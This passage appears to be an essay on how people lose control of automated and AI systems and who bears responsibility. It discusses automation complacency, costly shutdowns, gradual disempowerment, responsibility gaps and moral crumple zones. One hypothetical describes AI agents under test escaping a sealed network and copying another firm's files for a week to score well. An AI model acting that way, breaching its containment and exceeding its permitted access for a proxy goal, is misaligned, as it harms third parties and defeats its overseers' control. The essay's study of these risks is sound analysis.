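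Chin and colleagues cite the Swiss air force as an example of a lack of capacity. In 2014 it flew only during business hours, and when an incident happened outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians. If business hours means nine hours a day, five days a week, the force covered 45 of the 168 hours in a week, which gave it a 27% chance of being able to respond to an accident at a random time. It would have had almost no capacity to respond to an intruder who knew its schedule.

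The bank Wells Fargo had an alignment problem. It rewarded staff for the number of extra accounts that customers opened, allegedly so heavily that staff set up fake ones. The managers presumably wanted customers to use more of the bank's services, and they had chosen the number of accounts as a proxy for that. The staff remained in control and reliably achieved the goal they were paid to achieve, which is why the bank lost control of the goal it cared about.

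Many accidents fit more than one condition. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. If we take the launch date as given, the seal lacked the capacity to cope with the cold. But engineers had warned about the seal, and NASA was under pressure to fly 24 missions a year, so we could equally say that the goal of frequent launches conflicted with the goal of safe ones. The conditions are more useful as a list of things to check than as a way to classify accidents.

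Fixing one condition can also damage another. A delivery company that dictates every turn its drivers make will stop them from running private errands, but also from going round a closed bridge. It has made its drivers' goals fit its own by taking away some of their ability to handle surprises.

### When no machine gains the control that people lose

Two booksellers on Amazon once used pricing software that reacted to each other's prices, and the price of one book rose to more than $23 million. Suppose that one program always asked 99% of its rival's price and the other always asked 127%. Each round of changes would then multiply the price by

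0.99 × 1.27 ≈ 1.26

and a $50 book would pass $23 million after 57 rounds. If the programs updated their prices once a day, this would take about two months. The booksellers lost control of the price, since neither wanted a book that nobody would buy. The programs did not gain it. Neither could bring the price to any level in particular, because each only multiplied whatever the other had asked.

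People can also lose control because a machine gives them too much to deal with. Chin and colleagues give the examples of AI-generated fake evidence in courts and fake submissions to research journals. Suppose a journal's editors can read 100 papers a week and normally get 80. If programs write and send them another 920, the editors will have to reject most papers unread, and neither they nor the programs will control the quality of what the journal publishes.

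Most writers on AI use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Bales, whose 2024 paper Chin and colleagues summarise, describes three ways AI could disempower people: AI systems might exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The second can happen without a machine taking charge, and the booksellers and the editors experienced it on a small scale.

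The wider definition counts anything that stops people from reliably reaching their goals as a loss of control. That includes a flood or a strike, so the phrase no longer names a danger specific to AI. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that such losses have existed for a long time. Their definition is better for working out what people need to protect, while the narrower one is better for discussing how to restrain a particular machine.

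### Losing control at one level and keeping it at another

If the iceberg had opened only four of the Titanic's watertight compartments, the ship could have stayed afloat and probably sailed on to New York. The crew would have lost control of the compartments but not of the ship. The iceberg opened five, and the ship sank. Even then, as Chin and colleagues point out, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have got the passengers to New York. Control of a part, control of the ship and control of the passengers' safety are different things, and each loss led to the next only because nothing stopped it.

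People on the same ship also lost different amounts. The captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers reached America late and without their luggage. Chin and colleagues say these passengers maintained their higher goals. That describes the outcome correctly, but a passenger who survived because a lifeboat happened to have a seat left was lucky rather than in control.

The opposite can also happen, as when the tourist kept full control of his car but lost control of his holiday. A report that someone "lost control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who lost control and of what.

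A company can lose some control over a technology and keep some in the same failure. Suppose a company tests AI agents on a network it believes is sealed. The agents get out and spend a week copying files from another firm's computers, because the files might help them score well on the test. The company learns of this only when the other firm complains. It then shuts the agents down and postpones its next test.

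Three of the four conditions failed at least partly. The company did not sense what was happening for a week, and the barriers around the network lacked the capacity to hold the agents. The agents' goal of scoring well also did not fit the purpose of the test, which was to find out what they could do. But the company could still set goals and act on them. It temporarily lost control of the agents but could still decide whether to keep running them. Regaining control could not undo the copying.

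### Supervisors who stop checking

Someone can lose effective control of a machine while keeping nominal control, because the right to intervene lasts until somebody takes it away. One common cause of this loss is that the machine works well.

People who supervise a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it because they see no reason to, which psychologists call automation complacency. In a related tendency called automation bias, people trust the machine over other evidence, including what they can see for themselves. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as beginners, and found that training did little to prevent them. Complacency seems to be worse when the supervisor has other work to do, and it goes away when the machine is plainly unreliable. It differs from the fading attention that Bainbridge described, in which supervisors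 are too bored to keep watching.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software helps caseworkers decide which calls to a child-welfare hotline to follow up. Virginia Eubanks reports in her book *Automating Inequality* that caseworkers felt tempted to adjust their own estimates of the risk to match the software's. If a caseworker does this, the county no longer has two independent estimates of the risk to that child.

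We can work out when complacency outweighs the benefits of a better machine. If a machine makes a mistake in a share *e* of cases and its supervisor catches a share *c* of the mistakes, then the share of cases in which a mistake gets through is

*e*(1 − *c*)

Suppose a hospital uses three successive programs to check prescriptions, and that its pharmacist trusts each one more than the last.

| Program's error rate | Share of errors the pharmacist catches | Errors she prevents per 1,000 cases | Errors that get through per 1,000 cases |
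|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 3% | 20% | 6 | 24 |
| 0.5% | None | 0 | 5 |

The second program makes fewer than a third as many errors as the first, but more of them reach patients. In high-stakes work, the machine to avoid is one that works well enough for people to trust it but still needs their supervision. The third program is the safest, although it leaves the pharmacist with only nominal control over the prescriptions. That may be acceptable if somebody else, such as the hospital's chief pharmacist, can still tell when the program gets worse and replace it.

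These figures are invented, but the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled in 2024 show a similar pattern: adding people to an AI system that outperformed them made the results worse. The same trust can keep outsiders from checking a system. The AI Now Institute reported in 2018 that a risk-assessment system in Washington, D.C. had been in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, because people had assumed that someone had tested it rigorously.

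### A stop button that costs too much to press

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes another way to lose effective control. An organisation may keep the legal authority to switch a system off and physical access to the switch, but have no workable way to operate without the system.

Suppose Sofia runs a port where software schedules the cranes. A serious fault in the software would cause €10 million of damage. In the first year, her staff can go back to paper schedules within an hour, so switching the software off costs only €50,000. Ten years later nobody remembers how to use the paper schedules, and switching it off closes the port for three days at €1 million a day. If *p* is the probability that a warning is real, *L* the damage from a fault and *K* the cost of stopping, she should stop the software when

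*pL* > *K*

In the first year, she should stop it whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 0.5%. After ten years, she should wait until the chance is above 30%. Most faults look doubtful at first, so she will sensibly ignore many warnings she would have acted on in the first year, and some of them will be real.

Sofia can still turn the software off whenever she likes, so by Dennett's definition she still controls whether it runs. But she has lost much of her control over whether the port is both open and safe. She used to have two ways of running the port, and now she can only run it with the software or not run it at all.

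Stopping a machine may also not stop what it started. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a simple off switch works only if people recognise the danger in time, can find and reach the parts that cause it, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. If Sofia's software has already sent 40 ships their docking times, turning it off will not recall the ships.

The remedies are independent fallback systems, staff who keep the old skills, and rehearsals of the switch to the fallback. Sofia could run the port on paper one day a month. That would cost money, but it would keep *K* low and show whether she could still do it.

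### Severity, persistence and gradual loss

In a 2025 paper summarised by Chin and colleagues, Stix and colleagues classify losses of control by how severe they are and how long they last. When a truck driver skids on a wet road and recovers, the loss is neither severe nor lasting. A broken thermostat in an empty house may stay broken for years without harming anyone. The company whose agents got out of their network suffered a more severe but temporary loss. The worst losses are both severe and lasting, because nobody can step in to limit the harm.

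How severe a loss of control becomes often depends on factors outside the machine. Stix and colleagues consider where people use a system, what it can do there and what permissions it has. For example, a faulty program that is only a nuisance when sorting holiday photographs becomes dangerous if it can open the gates of a dam.

Severity depends partly on persistence, since small harms add up. A billing program that overcharges a million customers by €1 a month takes €120 million from them in ten years. Each customer's loss is so small that few will complain, which is one reason the program might run for ten years.

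People can also lose control gradually. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), again in the summary by Chin and colleagues, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over more of the work in each. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing control. A firm may replace its staff with software because its competitors have done so, and a government may rely on software for advice because it is quicker than a committee. Each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it, even if hardly anyone wants the overall result. The loss may be relative, meaning that people have a smaller share of influence but live as well as before, or absolute, meaning that they become less able to get what they need.

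Suppose that the share of a town's decisions that its residents make falls by 5% a year. It will be 60% of its original size after ten years and 21% after thirty, but no single year will look very different from the one before. Residents would notice a sudden loss of control, but someone who judged each year's change separately might find all thirty acceptable.

Humanity can lose control of its own development even if that control was never complete. Some writers disagree, arguing that humanity never had such control and so cannot lose it. Nobody has ever fully controlled an economy, but voters can dismiss a government, workers can strike and customers can shop elsewhere. Each of these gives people some ability to get what they want, and they can lose that ability.

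A better objection is that people can hand over decisions without losing the power to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the software, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these would fail. Sofia's case suggests how they might, since she kept her rights but lost her alternatives. However, a single port in that position can hire people from another port. Kulveit and colleagues propose estimating how much influence people have lost. Without such estimates, it is hard to tell a gradual loss of control from ordinary delegation.

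### Matthias's responsibility gap

When a machine does harm that nobody controlled, people still want to know who is responsible. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for a growing class of machines the answer is nobody. His argument has six steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do in light of them.
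2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer has that control.
3. A machine that learns while people are using it changes the rules by which it acts.
4. So neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
5. So neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case.
6. People will not stop using such machines, so there will be more and more harm for which nobody is responsible.

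The second step depends on the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. An operator who uses the machine according to the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

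Learning machines have no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift's program has changed since it left the factory. The error is not necessarily a defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn.

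The weakest step is from the fourth to the fifth. The manufacturer can predict that the lift will sometimes strand somebody, though not that it will strand this executive on this day. Similarly, a man who lets a bad-tempered dog run loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though he could not predict whom. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls that a different point, but it may be the only responsibility anyone wanted to assign to the manufacturer.

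Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms, since he did the best he could. But the programmer chose to accept more of them and could estimate how many there would be, so he had a good deal of control over their number. He had a good reason for his choice, which justifies it but doesn't mean he lacked control.

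Matthias's case of a vehicle on Mars shows that an accident can be nobody's responsibility even when the machine does not learn. A technician on Earth steers the vehicle through a sandstorm with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias agrees that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents. If we accept this outcome, we need a reason to object when nobody is responsible for an accident involving a vehicle that steers itself.

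### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. Suppose a city buys software from a private firm to detect benefit fraud. The software wrongly flags a widow called Hanna, and her payments stop. (AI systems in the Netherlands have wrongly flagged real applicants.) Four kinds of responsibility could be missing in this case.

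| Gap | What is missing | In Hanna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone to blame for a wrong, because everyone involved has a good excuse | Nobody could have predicted or prevented this mistake |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | Her caseworker cannot tell her why the payments stopped |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | The council cannot inspect software that belongs to the firm |
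| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and act on it | The engineers measured only how much fraud the software found |

All of these gaps can arise without machine learning. Large bureaucracies had culpability gaps long before AI because so many people contribute to each decision. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI involves more people still, and adds software that its users may not understand.

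Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to care about missing culpability. People who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to get compensation. Victims with no proper target for their anger may also feel helpless or look for a scapegoat.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If the city compensates Hanna from a fund, she gets her money but still doesn't know why the payments stopped. Software whose decisions could be explained would help her caseworker answer her, but the engineers might still measure only the fraud it found. The paper calls it "solutionism" to expect one technical or legal remedy to deal with all four gaps.

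However, "gap" has two meanings in this list. A culpability gap exists when nobody meets the conditions for blame. An active responsibility gap exists when somebody has a duty and does not recognise it or act on it, and that person may well deserve blame. If Hanna's engineers should have tested for false alarms and never did, they are to blame, and what seemed to be a culpability gap is only an active responsibility gap.

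### Accidents, indirect blame and control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks generalise that thought to argue that there are no responsibility gaps. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. They count both organisations and machines that act without supervision as artificial agents.

A person deserves blame for failing in a duty only if she can respond to moral reasons, caused the harm, and knew or should have known that she was doing wrong. Even then, she may have a justification, such as a more urgent duty, or an excuse, such as coercion. If a machine causes harm and nobody, at any stage, did anything wrong without a justification or excuse, the harm was an accident for which nobody deserves blame, so there is no gap in responsibility. Otherwise, somebody could and should have prevented the harm earlier,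 and that person is indirectly to blame, like a drunk driver who could have stopped drinking while he was still sober.

In Matthias's last example, a robot pet learns that it can save its battery by galloping, and it injures a small child while galloping round an apartment. If its makers had good reason to think that it could never move fast enough to hurt anyone, the injury was an accident. If they knew that it might change the way it walked but did not limit its speed, they are indirectly to blame. In neither case is there blame that cannot be assigned to anyone.

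A machine that could respond to moral reasons could itself be to blame. Some philosophers treat organisations this way. David Copp imagined an organisation that does wrong although every member has a justification or an excuse, and concluded that the organisation itself must be to blame. The same could be true of a hospital if it can respond to moral reasons, but not of the robot pet, which cannot.

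The argument is harder to apply when blame comes in degrees. Suppose 100 engineers each skip one minor check, and a patient dies because all 100 skipped theirs. Each deserves only a little blame, even though the total may seem far too small for a death, because blame depends on what a person did and knew. A small lapse is still small when its result is terrible. A driver who glances at a road sign for a second too long and hits a cyclist has done something sad but only slightly wrong. The same may be true of the 100 engineers, unless someone was responsible for making sure they did the checks.

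If no blame is missing, these cases must be so troubling for another reason, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think is a shortage of control. A control gap is the difference between the control an agent actually exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. The robot pet can choose how to move, but it does not take care around children as a decent person would. The gap exposes other people to risks that nobody should impose on them, so there is a duty to close it or at least reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

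They suggest four ways to do so: making artificial agents into moral agents, giving people meaningful control over them, engineering them to be safe, and using social control. The first is well out of reach for the robot pet. A parent could stop it with a remote control, its makers could limit its speed and pad its corners, and the law could forbid its sale to families with small children.

People can find a control gap before anything goes wrong, which makes the concept useful in practice. If the robot gallops round the apartment for 200 days and hits the child on the 201st, a responsibility gap could appear only on that last day, but the control gap existed from the first day and would have existed even if the robot had never hit anyone.

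But somebody must decide who has the duty to close a control gap. Otherwise, the makers may expect parents to supervise the robot, the parents may assume that a toy on sale is safe, and the regulator may wait for complaints. The duty will then go unperformed, which is the active responsibility gap again. So although control gaps are a better guide to what needs fixing, we still need an account of responsibility to settle who should fix it.

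In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) later proposed replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is difficulty in finding out who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a wrong distribution of control. The two need different remedies, though Hanna could face both at once. If somebody at the firm that sold the city its software ignored a warning, but no record shows who, better records would help. If the firm can alter the software and the city cannot even switch it off, the city needs a new contract rather than better records.

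### Responsibility with little or no control

One difficulty with Matthias's first premise, that responsibility requires control, is how much difference a person's action must make. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour the same amount of a substance into a lake. Two of these amounts are enough to poison the lake, so no one person's action made a difference to whether it was poisoned. Fischer and Ravizza's account seems to imply that none of the three is responsible, which is hard to believe.

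van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker requirement, on which there need only be some possible scenario in which the person's action makes a difference. Each of the three passes, because if only one of the others had poured, a second amount would have settled the matter. They admit that this may be too weak. I would have made a difference to almost anything in some scenario or other, as would a passer-by who emptied a teaspoon of the stuff into the lake. But something between the two requirements seems right, and machines built by many people will need it, since often no single contribution is decisive.

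Other kinds of responsibility require less control than blame does. If you suddenly slap somebody during a conversation, she may fairly ask you why, even if you had a seizure and are not to blame, because she has good reason to think that you were in control. If you hurt her, you may also have to help her or call a doctor. You could not have prevented the slap, but this duty requires control over the remedy, which you now have.

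The makers of the robot pet can owe the child's parents an explanation and the cost of treatment even if the injury was an accident. Much of what Hanna and the parents want does not depend on finding someone to blame.

People can also take responsibility for something they do not yet control. Van de Poel and Sand mention Greta Thunberg, Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King, who committed themselves to causes far beyond their power at the time. Taking responsibility can lead people to seek control, although we usually hold people responsible because they already have it. An engineer who finds that nobody is watching for faults in an old program might take on the job and then ask for the access she needs. Such a commitment is often more than morality demands, so a company cannot count on it.

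### Moral crumple zones

People sometimes blame a harm on somebody who could hardly have prevented it, which is the opposite of a harm with nobody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents and their media coverage, and describes how responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator."

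A column in The Observer lists three examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 and the safety driver in the Uber car. The pilots made mistakes, but they were the last in a long chain of people who could have made them. They had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings, in a situation that the aircraft's designers had not equipped them to understand quickly.

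Moral crumple zones arise easily when people keep nominal control after losing effective control. The pharmacist who trusts her program still signs every prescription, and Sofia still has the switch. After an accident, the signature and the switch are easy to find, but it is harder to see that over ten years they gradually stopped giving the two women effective control. People who want a culprit then blame the pharmacist or Sofia. If Matthias persuades people that nobody is responsible for what learning machines do, they may look harder for somebody to blame and settle on whoever was closest.

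The nearest person may still deserve some of the blame, since Elish's definition covers people who had limited control. The safety driver in Tempe could probably have helped by watching the road, although her employer had given her a job that people do badly. It is fair to blame her for her part, but blaming her for the whole accident ignores the control that others had.

An employer can look for such cases before an accident happens by asking, for each person who would have to answer for a harm, what they would see, how long they would have, and what they could do in that time. If a hospital pharmacist has six seconds for each prescription, she cannot check it, and her signature shows only that she was there. The hospital can give her more time or stop asking her to sign. Dismissing her after a death would not fix the problem, because the next pharmacist would have the same six seconds.
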